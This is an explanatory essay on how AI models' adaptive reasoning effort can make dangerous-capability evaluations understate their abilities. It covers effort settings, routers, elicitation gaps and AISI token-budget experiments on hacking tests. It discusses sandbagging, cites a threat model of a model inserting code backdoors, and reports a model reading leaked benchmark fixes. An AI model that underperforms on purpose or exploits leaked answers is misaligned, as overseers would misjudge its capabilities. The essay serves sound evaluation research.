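# Do dangerous-capability tests underestimate AI systems that spend less effort on easy-looking requests?

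## How AI systems decide how much to think, and what capability tests measure

Large language models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can write out their reasoning before they answer, and current versions vary its length from one request to the next. Reasoning costs money and makes users wait, and many requests don't need it. The companies that build these models also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with severe harm, for example through biology or cyberattacks. The results help decide how strong a model's safeguards have to be. These tests may underestimate a model that reasons too little about a question that looks easy and gets it wrong, when an attacker who pushed the same model harder would have got the right answer.

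A programmer might want to know whether any input can crash a function that reads dates from a file. She could type "quick q, can anything crash this?" or she could write "Determine whether any input can crash this function. This takes multistep reasoning, so check every branch before you answer." The code and the right answer are the same in both cases. If the function crashes only on a leap day in a file with no header, finding the fault means following two branches at once. A system that takes the casual message for a simple question may skim the code and reply that it looks fine. The longer message is more likely to trigger the slow check that finds the fault. This example is invented, but the longer wording is close to advice in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a documentation page for programmers who build on Claude. To get more reasoning, the page suggests the wording "This task involves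 multistep reasoning. Think carefully before responding."

A request's apparent difficulty is how hard it looks to the system before it starts work. Its required budget is the least reasoning a given model needs to get the task right. Rationing reasoning by apparent difficulty works well as long as the two rise and fall together, but the date function is a case where they don't match.

### Test-time compute

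A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes some computation. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. The simplest way to use more of it is to write more tokens before the answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in its guide for programmers that its models use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. A system that misjudges a request can therefore use far less or far more computation than the request needs.

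A model that reasons before answering can write down an intermediate result and build on it, drop an approach that isn't working, and go back over its steps, while a model that answers at once has to find the answer within the computation behind its first few words. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, attributes these reasoning habits to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. A system can also use compute for several attempts in parallel, as GPT-5's "pro" setting did.

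More reasoning often raises accuracy, though with diminishing returns. Anthropic's *Effort* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, gets most of the gain by the "high" setting, and that gains above it are uneven. On the older Claude Opus 4.7, the top setting could lead to overthinking on some less demanding tasks. The loss at lower settings is clearer. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* warns that at low and medium effort the model will be less capable on harder tasks than at higher settings. These are a vendor's summaries, written to help customers save money, and they give no figures. They do show that the same model has different capabilities at different settings, which is why OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's performance as a curve across effort levels.

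### Effort settings

An effort setting leaves the judgement of difficulty to a person. The user of an app, or the programmer whose software calls the model, picks a level. On Claude, the system then writes that level into the prompt, so the model receives it as part of the text it reads. Claude has five levels:

| Level | Effect on Claude's thinking | Anthropic's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| low | As little as possible; none on simple tasks | Simple work where speed and cost matter most |
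| medium | A moderate amount; sometimes none on simple queries | Multistep work that has to balance speed, cost and quality |
| high | Thinks on most requests that benefit, and deeply on complex ones | Complex reasoning and difficult coding |
| xhigh | More often and more deeply than at high | Tasks of over half an hour, with token budgets in the millions |
| max | Most readily and most deeply, with no limit on length | The deepest analysis, and measuring a model's ceiling |

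Anthropic's effort setting affects every token of a response, including the model's reasoning and the commands it uses to operate tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, is more likely at low effort to skip a search, leave out a check or stop early when it works from a long set of instructions. In a test that asks a model to carry out a task with tools, low effort can therefore lead the model to take fewer actions as well as reason less.

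If a programmer doesn't set an effort level, the model uses its default, which can differ between models. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a request written for Opus 5 without an explicit level runs one step lower on Opus 5.5. The same level name can also mean different things on different models. Anthropic calibrated Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from Sonnet 5, and advises customers to measure again instead of carrying a setting over. An evaluator who runs an unchanged test script on a newer model could therefore lower the effort unintentionally.

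OpenAI lets programmers set reasoning effort to none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh or max, but each model supports only some of these settings. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, does not accept "none". The default for Google's `thinking_level` control differs widely between models. Google Cloud lists it as medium for Gemini 3.8 Flash and, among older models, minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and high for the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

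### Adaptive thinking

In adaptive thinking, the model decides how much to reason about each request. Claude assesses how complex the input is, then either answers directly or writes out reasoning first, choosing how long that reasoning should be. According to Anthropic, a simple factual question may get no reasoning, while a multistep mathematics problem or a difficult debugging task gets longer reasoning. When Claude works with tools, it decides again after each result.

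The effort level affects how readily Claude thinks, but how much it thinks also depends on the request. OpenAI's models behave similarly, using fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level. So a person can choose "high" and still get a short answer to a question that looks trivial.

Anthropic calls Claude's choice of whether to think on a given turn "promptable", meaning that ordinary language can change it. A programmer can make Claude more or less likely to think on every request by adding guidance to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A user can encourage thinking on a single turn by adding "Please think hard before responding", or discourage it with "Answer directly without deliberating". Anthropic warns that the effect can be sensitive to exact wording, and advises programmers to try a more direct phrase if they don't get the behaviour they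 want.

The documentation covers only instructions that explicitly mention thinking, so it doesn't show whether a casual tone, a short question or a familiar-looking format has the same effect. Phrases that discourage thinking also work less well on the newest models. In Anthropic's own testing, the discouraging phrase didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, and it is also unreliable on Haiku 5.5. If an explicit request to hurry has so little effect on Fable 5.2, an offhand "quick q" may have even less, though a model could ignore instructions about thinking and still misjudge how hard a question is.

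Reasoning is also uneven within long tasks. The first request after a new user message typically carries most of it. Later requests that only process a tool's output can involve no reasoning, even at xhigh and max, and reasoning per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of the same documentation that Claude "always thinks" at max, but the current version doesn't guarantee reasoning on every request at any level. The models may have changed, or Anthropic may just have worded the current version more carefully. Either way, choosing the highest setting doesn't prove that the model reasoned at every step. An evaluator can check, because Anthropic's interface reports how many thinking tokens were used for each response.

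A stronger argument for adaptive thinking than saving computation is that it may improve performance. According to *Adaptive thinking*, documentation from AWS, the Amazon cloud service that resells Claude, it "reliably drives better performance" on Claude Opus 4.6 than a fixed thinking budget does, though AWS gives no numbers there. The claim is plausible because a fixed budget can be too small for the hardest problems. But it concerns overall performance, and a method that does better overall can still fall short on questions that look easier than they are.

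### Routers

A router is a separate component that reads a request and chooses which model or mode will answer it. The best-known example arrived in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. At the time, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder problems, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI said the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead.

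OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use about when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. Only the last directly measures accuracy. A router trained partly on preferences may learn to send requests to the fast model because users are satisfied with its answers, even if some of those answers are wrong.

When a router underestimates a request's difficulty, it sends the request to a weaker model, whereas the same mistake in adaptive thinking leaves the request with the same model, which thinks for less time. OpenAI gave programmers direct access to the reasoning model, so they could avoid the router, as could an evaluator or attacker with the same access.

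OpenAI has since given most of the choice back to users. During the GPT-5.2 period, it stopped sending free users' questions to the reasoning model automatically, according to the release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. By the time of GPT-5.4, The Decoder reported, automatic switching had become an option in a configuration menu. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced a slider for Plus and Pro subscribers. One model now gave both instant and slower answers, and the slider set how much thought went into each. Free users got a "Think" button for harder questions.

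ChatGPT's present slider has the positions Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, although not every plan includes all of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. GPT-6 Sol answers at every position except Pro, which uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. In company workspaces on the Business plan, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically when a user has selected Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says this no longer happens on those plans, except in workspaces with specialised medical routing. Usage limits can also change the model, so a subscriber on the $200 plan who runs out of GPT-6 Pro for the week moves to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. These mechanisms all differ from a fallback, which sends a request to a weaker model when a safety classifier fires and so depends on how risky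 the request looks rather than how hard.

### Hard caps and soft guidance

On Claude, `max_tokens` is a hard cap on the reasoning and the answer combined, while effort is soft guidance about how much of that allowance to use. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI has the same two controls, with `max_output_tokens` as the cap. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* says that Google's models treat thinking levels as relative guidelines, with no strict guarantee about tokens.

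When a token cap is too low, evaluators can tell from the number of incomplete responses. Reasoning counts towards the cap, so a model can use all its tokens before it starts writing its answer. OpenAI's interface then marks the response as incomplete. The company recommends that programmers reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

A generous token limit can hide the opposite problem, too little reasoning. Suppose an evaluator allows 100,000 tokens for a question, but the model uses only 400 because the question looks easy. The response arrives complete, with no error. The evaluator can truthfully report a limit of 100,000 tokens, but that limit sets no minimum. Only the number of tokens used would show how little the model reasoned, and a low number isn't by itself evidence of a mistake, since many questions need no more.

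A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write during one attempt at a task. In a task with many steps, a cap on each response is not a token budget, because the whole attempt can use far more tokens than the cap. Claude's `max_tokens`, for example, applies separately to each request in a series of tool calls.

Developers have also withdrawn some of the finer controls. For Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, Google Cloud let users set a number of thinking tokens, though only as a soft limit. Claude once had a manual thinking budget too, but several of the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an error if a programmer tries to set one, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Thinking is always on in those two models, so no one can switch it off by accident. But someone who wants a set amount of reasoning has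 to rely on effort levels and the wording of the prompt.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is for

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out which safeguards a model needs. At OpenAI, these evaluations are part of the Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels at which a model needs stronger protection. In biology, the High threshold is the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. A model that OpenAI treats as High gets extra safeguards, which can include safety training, automatic checks on requests during use, and monitoring.

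Evidence near a capability threshold is seldom clear. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence the model met the definition. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) placed the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna at High in both biology and cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement. When a developer takes such precautions, a somewhat low score may make no difference. A low score is most dangerous when a developer relies on it to conclude that a model is still below the threshold.

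A dangerous-capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do. Average behaviour matters more for many other purposes, such as finding out how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice to ordinary users at ordinary settings. But an attacker can choose the highest effort his plan allows, rephrase a question that got a low-effort answer and throw away failures, and one success in twenty tries may be enough. OpenAI followed this division in its August tests, running content-safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where most use takes place, and capability tests at the highest, "to get an upper bound of capabilities". A good score shows that a model can do at least that well, but a poor score is weaker evidence of its limits, because the model might have done better under other conditions.

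Elicitation means finding those other conditions, so that a model performs as well as it can. It covers choosing the prompts, effort, tools and number of attempts. Evaluators often also use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or safeguards, so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they measure and what a capable, motivated user could get from the same model.

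Two parts of that gap involve compute, and they need different remedies. The first, which can be called the "allocation gap", arises because the system chose to use less compute than it was allowed, as in the case of the 400 tokens. The second, the "budget gap", arises because the evaluation allowed less compute than an attacker could buy. Raising the cap may close a budget gap, but it does not help when the model would not have come near the cap anyway.

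Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A model that hurries through a question because it looks easy isn't sandbagging, since it would have hurried through the same question from a customer. Haste and sandbagging can produce identical scores, and a short reasoning record is consistent with either. An evaluator who suspects haste can rephrase the question so that it clearly requires effort, then see whether the answer improves. A sandbagging model might spend longer on the new version and still fail it.

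## When uneven effort makes a test score too low: a worked model

Low effort is only one reason an attacker might get better results from a model than an evaluator did, and simple algebra can separate it from the others. Let p(t, b) be the probability that the model solves task t using compute b. An evaluator chooses a wording x for the task and sets a compute limit c. The model then uses some amount b, up to c, depending on how hard the wording makes the task look.

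This assumes that wording affects performance only by changing how much the model reasons, but wording can also help directly. The longer message about the date function included an instruction to check every branch, which is useful advice as well as a sign of difficulty. An experimenter who wants to measure only the effect of haste has to leave such hints out.

Four scores follow, each an average over the tasks in the test:

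| Score | What happens on each task |
|---|---|
| M, the measured score | The system picks b from the evaluator's wording; M averages over all the wordings in the test |
| F | The model spends the evaluator's whole allowance, c |
| G | The model spends the larger amount that an attacker could buy |
| A, the attacker's score | The attacker uses whichever wording, budget and method works best |

The allocation gap is F − M and the budget gap is G − F. The remaining gap, A − G, comes from tools, fine-tuning (further training of the model), repeated attempts, and using less reasoning where that works better. The three gaps add up to A − M, the whole elicitation gap.

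A − M can't be negative, because an attacker can always copy what the evaluator did, but F − M can be negative if longer reasoning makes the answers worse. A is an upper bound that real attackers may not reach, because it assumes that they either know which method will work or can recognise a right answer.

### One model, two wordings

In this invented example, a model solves 30% of a test's tasks when it reasons a little and 60% when it reasons a lot. It reasons a lot 40% of the time when the tasks are worded to look easy, and 90% of the time when they are worded to look hard. It therefore scores 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42% on the easy-looking version and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57% on the hard-looking version. If it always reasoned a lot, it would score 60%, so the allocation gap is 18 points for the easy-looking version and 3 points for the hard-looking one.

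If the developer has set a threshold at 50%, the same model falls above or below it depending only on how the questions are worded. In a test that mixes the two wordings, the score drops below 50% once about 47% of the questions look easy. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce the random error but not the bias, so the evaluator would become more confident in a number that is too low.

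The gap is smaller when reasoning helps less. If a lot of reasoning raised success only from 55% to 60%, the easy-looking wording would lower the score by 3 points instead of 18. A test of memorised facts might show no gap at all, even if the system did little reasoning on every question.

Haste also makes each failure less informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate depends on the test procedure as well as the model, and that a failure is informative only if a capable model would have been less likely to fail than an incapable one. Suppose that an incapable model would fail 80% of these tasks however long it reasoned. At high effort the capable model fails 40% of the time, so the incapable model is twice as likely to fail, and each failure provides one bit of evidence in Kaur's units. With the easy-looking wording the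 capable model fails 58% of the time, and each failure provides only 0.46 bits. The evaluator would need more than twice as many failures, on independent tasks, to be equally sure that the model was safe.

### Five attempts

The attacker might also be able to try each task five times and recognise a success, as he could if the task were to write a program that either works or doesn't. If every task has the same 60% chance of success at high effort and the attempts are independent, all five fail only 0.4⁵ of the time, or about 1%, so the attacker scores about 99%. But the average would also be 60% if attempts always succeeded on three fifths of the tasks and always failed on the rest, and five attempts would then leave the score at 60%. An evaluator who runs each task once can't tell these two cases apart.

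Repeated attempts can also make up for too little reasoning on any one attempt, as long as the system decides anew each time how much to reason. For the last column of this table, we assume that half of the solvable tasks need only a little reasoning and the other half need a lot.

| Wording or setting | One attempt | Five attempts, same chance on every task | Five attempts, three fifths of tasks solvable |
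|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-looking wording | 42% | 93% | 58% |
| Hard-looking wording | 57% | 99% | 60% |
| Effort fixed high | 60% | 99% | 60% |

With the easy-looking wording, at least one of five attempts will usually get a lot of reasoning, and one is enough. If the system instead gives the same tasks little reasoning every time, the 58% falls back to 42%, and the attacker has to change the wording or the setting to do better.

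Retries at a fixed low setting resemble that last case, and they can be a poor substitute for effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, used published runs on 113 long programming tasks to calculate how models would perform if allowed one retry after a failed check. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, would solve 2.8% of the tasks with two attempts at low effort and 70.6% with two at the "xhigh" setting. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol would solve 59.6% and 79.9%. Even with a retry, a test that ran Luna at low effort would therefore miss nearly all of the ability it shows at xhigh.

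### Difficulty as the shortest sufficient reasoning

An exact definition of the required budget simplifies the algebra. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split a model's written reasoning into steps and forced the model to answer after each one. They defined a question's difficulty as the amount of reasoning before the first right answer. This measure applies only to that model, and it is undefined if the model never gives the right answer.

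Suppose the model always succeeds at a task if it spends the budget the task requires, and always fails if it spends less. The allocation gap is then the share of tasks that required no more than the evaluator allowed, but on which the model spent less than required. The budget gap is the share that required more than the evaluator allowed but no more than an attacker could buy.

Other researchers measure difficulty by how long a model actually reasons. *DyCon* (2026) does this to control the length of reasoning, and the measure suits that purpose. It would be circular here, because any question the system answered after little reasoning would count as easy, and the allocation gap would disappear by definition.

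Required budgets are often small. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the open model Qwen3 wrote 372.5 steps on average, but its first right answer came after 29.9. On many of the picture-based questions that Caldarella and colleagues tried, the models could answer without any written reasoning. These figures are lower bounds on the required budget, because every extra step gives the model another chance to hit the right answer by luck. But they suggest that models use too much effort on benchmark questions more often than too little, which keeps the average allocation gap down.

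Even when a task requires little effort, a system may spend less than it needs. The tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) are meant to be simple for people. On a measure that requires success in all four attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% at its minimal setting, where it wrote no reasoning, and 44.7% at high effort. Low effort was enough for 78% of that improvement. A system that judged these tasks easy and answered without reasoning would therefore have lost most of its score.

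### When the gap closes and when it survives

The allocation gap disappears if the evaluator sets effort high and the model uses that much effort. It also disappears if the system estimates difficulty well enough to give every task it could complete within the allowance at least the budget that task requires. The estimates don't have to be more accurate than that. A system that spends ten times more effort than it needs on trivial questions wastes money, but it usually answers them correctly.

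Today's effort settings guide how many tokens a system uses but don't guarantee a particular amount. Suppose a system would use 400 tokens when a task is worded casually and 4,000 when it is worded carefully, and the top setting multiplies both by five, to 2,000 and 20,000. If the task needs 3,000 tokens, the system will still fail the casually worded version, even at the top setting.

These numbers are invented, but Sun and colleagues found that the effort setting works more like a multiplier than a cap. Across eight models, tasks that a model solved at every setting took up to 42 times as much effort at the highest setting as at the lowest. This is also evidence against a large gap at high settings, because the models used a lot of effort even when a low setting was enough.

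The multiplier has no effect when the model does no reasoning. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5 720 forced-choice prompts at each effort level. The model visibly reasoned on none of them at medium effort and on 157 (22%) at max. The prompts tested which values the model expresses, so skipping the reasoning did not necessarily reduce accuracy. But a test report that listed only "max effort" would have omitted that the model answered most prompts without visible reasoning.

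Sun and colleagues asked models to read a task description and choose the lowest effort level that would still solve the task. Their choices were not consistently better than random ones. This was a harsh test of judgement, because most models chose in a separate low-effort call, before doing any work. Unless it answers immediately, a model can discover while reasoning that a problem is harder than it looked, and carry on. *DyCon* argues that a model's estimate of difficulty changes as it reasons.

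A system that decides at each step how carefully to think has more chances to think too little on a long task. If a task had ten steps that all needed careful thought, and the system thought carefully about each one 90% of the time, it would do so on all ten only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so 90% of the time. Real tasks are less demanding than this, because many steps are routine and a model can often notice and fix its mistakes.

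### When more reasoning lowers the score

The worked model has so far left out the possibility that more reasoning hurts. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) offered early evidence of this effect. On mathematics questions padded with misleading details, Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Caldarella and colleagues use the term "harmful overthinking" for cases where a model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one. Qwen3 got 58.3% of its AIME problems right, but would have scored 91.7% if it had stopped at its first right answer each time.

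Nobody could get that whole gain, because knowing when to stop requires the answer key. Caldarella and colleagues tried a rule that didn't need the key, stopping the picture-reading models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, and average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. An attacker who can test answers as they come, say by running the code, could get more of the gain.

If longer reasoning spoils enough answers, F − M turns negative. In the invented example, suppose the system succeeds 60% of the time with little reasoning and 50% with much reasoning. It then scores 56% on the easy-looking wording, 51% on the hard-looking one, and only 50% when effort is fixed high.

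Raising a real model's effort setting does sometimes lower its score. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, ran two models on the same 200 questions at low and high effort. With high effort, Sol's score rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. At high effort, all six models handled conflict worse and gave in more often.

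The evidence for other cases where more effort lowered the score is weaker. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85.4% at high effort and 82.0% at xhigh, while Kimi K3 fell from 80.9% at high to 73.0% at max. But they ran each task only once per effort level. When they checked other tasks with four runs each, higher effort failed tasks that lower effort had solved about as often as would be expected by chance. On the AIME, where they ran every problem ten times, the highest effort setting they tested was best or tied for best for seven of the eight models.

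Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced a smaller open model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, to reason for set lengths. Its AIME accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000, a drop of about half a problem in a set of 60. Their count of right answers turning wrong is also flawed. It should include every such change from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting length increases, but it grows. They also found that easy problems stop benefiting from more reasoning at about 1,500 tokens, compared with 8,000 for hard ones. This finding is more plausible, and it fits the idea that each task has its own required budget.

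The top setting is usually a good first guess at a model's best score, but also trying a lower one takes little extra compute and helps in case the lower one scores better. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 solved 84.3% of tasks when Sun and colleagues started at low effort and retried failures at max, against 73.0% at max alone. Part of that gain came from the second attempt. When they compared policies on the 113 programming tasks, allowing one retry under each, two attempts at high effort beat a low attempt followed by a high one on all five models.

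A higher score at high effort isn't always evidence of more skill either. On 44 software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at xhigh. The folders it worked in still contained the official fixes in the project's history, and the model read them on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both settings. Without that correction, an evaluator would have measured an allocation gap of about 16 points that mostly reflected leaked answers, which are unlikely to be available for a dangerous task in the real world.

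### From a test score to a bound on risk

The reasoning from a test score to a ceiling on risk has four steps in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety organisation:

1. Specify a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it.
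3. Elicit the model's capabilities, with a procedure meant to put an upper bound on its performance.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to a bound on the original risk.

Rationing makes the third step invalid. In the worked example, the evaluator would take 42% as the most the model can do, although the same model reaches 60% with no new tools or training. The same problem can affect the fourth step, where evaluators build a proxy from easier parts of a dangerous task and assume the model will do at least as well on the parts as on the whole. The parts may also look easier, so the model may put less effort into them than they require, even though the full task would have prompted it to work carefully.

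Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could get out of a model, for example by building tools around it or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what a model might do because real inputs bring out behaviour that the test inputs didn't. Uneven effort matters most for human-bounding elicitation, which Redwood judges by whether the testers who play the attackers have more labour and skill than the attackers they stand in for. That comparison is incomplete when a model spends less effort on easy-looking requests, because a team of experts that asks each question once, casually and at the default setting, may get less out of the model than an amateur who asks five times in five ways. Uneven effort can also affect generalization-bounding elicitation, if a request in real use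 looks harder than its counterpart in the test and gets more reasoning.

Redwood also describes how a developer could argue that prompting a helpful-only model is enough. The developer first lists behaviours that might lower the model's score, such as sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, or imitating a human instead of using the best strategy available. Haste also belongs on that list. The developer then argues that helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours, because a habit that appears everywhere will also appear in training, where it lowers the model's reward.

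Haste does show up everywhere, but training may reward it. Sun and colleagues report that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, penalised the model for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a penalty for every token. Training a model not to refuse does not discourage it from saving tokens, so a helpful-only model can answer a dangerous question without refusing and still answer it too quickly.

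## Experiments that give models larger token budgets

An evaluator can measure the budget gap by rerunning a test with a much higher token limit, closer to what an attacker could buy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published such an experiment in June 2026. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests. Together, the seven benchmarks cover 12 models, all released between April 2025 and April 2026.

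| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Complete jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repair real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems by writing code | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields, without tools | 100 | 5 million |
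| HealthBench Hard | Respond to difficult medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Capture-the-flag | Break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag" | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

The new runs tested six models, three successive releases from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. Under the first, the model learned only that the software had saved its answer. Under the second, it learned whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. The earlier hacking runs resembled the second condition.

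A higher token limit doesn't help a model that runs out of room for its notes or stops at its first answer, so McFadyen and colleagues dealt with both problems. When the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with the model's summary of it. After each answer, a message invited the model to refine it or try something substantially different, up to 999 answers. An attempt ended early if a separate model judged that at least three answers in a row meant the same thing.

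### Success curves and plateaus

Let sᵢ be the best score that attempt i ever reached, and κᵢ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. After t tokens, the attempt counts as

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The success curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. If three of four attempts succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 6 million tokens, the curve is at 50% at 1 million tokens and 75% at 10 million.

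One long run also provides a score for every smaller budget. This saves a lot of compute, but it assumes that a model given a smaller budget would work the same way until it ran out, rather than pace itself to finish in time.

The curve can never fall, because a right answer still counts if the model later replaces it with a wrong one, so it can't show the harmful overthinking described in the previous section. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

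To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget. If y is the score in percentage points,

g = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Here g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth counted as weak if g was below 1 point. By this rule, a curve is still growing if the last doubling of tokens adds more than about 0.3 points. One or two late successes may be enough to pass this threshold. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, it takes two successes in 500 attempts, and on the 12 FrontierMath problems it takes one in 60.

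By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models that AISI tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. Three of five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the others. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam between the usual budget and the 5-million-token limit. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

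### Gains beyond the usual budgets

An evaluator would also want to know how much a test at the usual budget misses. The usual budget was hard to establish because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit. The public rankings for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro limit time or the number of turns, so they used their own runs to estimate how many tokens a model would have spent when it reached that limit. The last column of this table divides their average gain by the number of tenfold increases from the usual budget to the larger one.

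| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks negligible only because the token budget barely grew. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose faster there than on Humanity's Last Exam, although a slope measured over such a short range is rough. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold and the score barely changed. The average gains also conceal wide variation, with the paper reporting a spread of about 11 points around the gain on FrontierMath and 10 around the gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

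The starting point for Terminal-Bench, 7.3 million tokens, was generous because it corresponds to the longest time limit of any task, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, and the shortest limit, 10 minutes, corresponds to an estimated 932,000 tokens.

This explains most of the difference from *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the research for a wider audience. The summary reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of that gain had already happened by 7.3 million tokens, so the paper's calculation leaves it out.

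The 25% is probably also a relative increase, not a gain in percentage points. The FrontierMath score rose by 11.7 points to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%, and AISI's summary gives about 22% for mathematics and academic questions together. If the software figure is also relative, an evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed about 13 points, and one who stopped at 7.3 million would have missed about one.

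### Hacking tests

Only the last two benchmarks measure a dangerous capability directly. AISI had first reported large budget effects on such tests in March 2026, in work with Irregular, an AI security company. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models from November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical settings allowed, while older models gained less from the increase.

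Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in a suite of 71. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, though the samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely. AISI illustrates the danger of testing with too small a budget by describing a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold.

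Capture-the-flag tasks test single skills. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together. Folkerts and colleagues at AISI described one range, The Last Ones, in a March 2026 paper. AISI estimates that the range would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI, so a test capped at 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI uses for some comparisons, would have recorded no completions.

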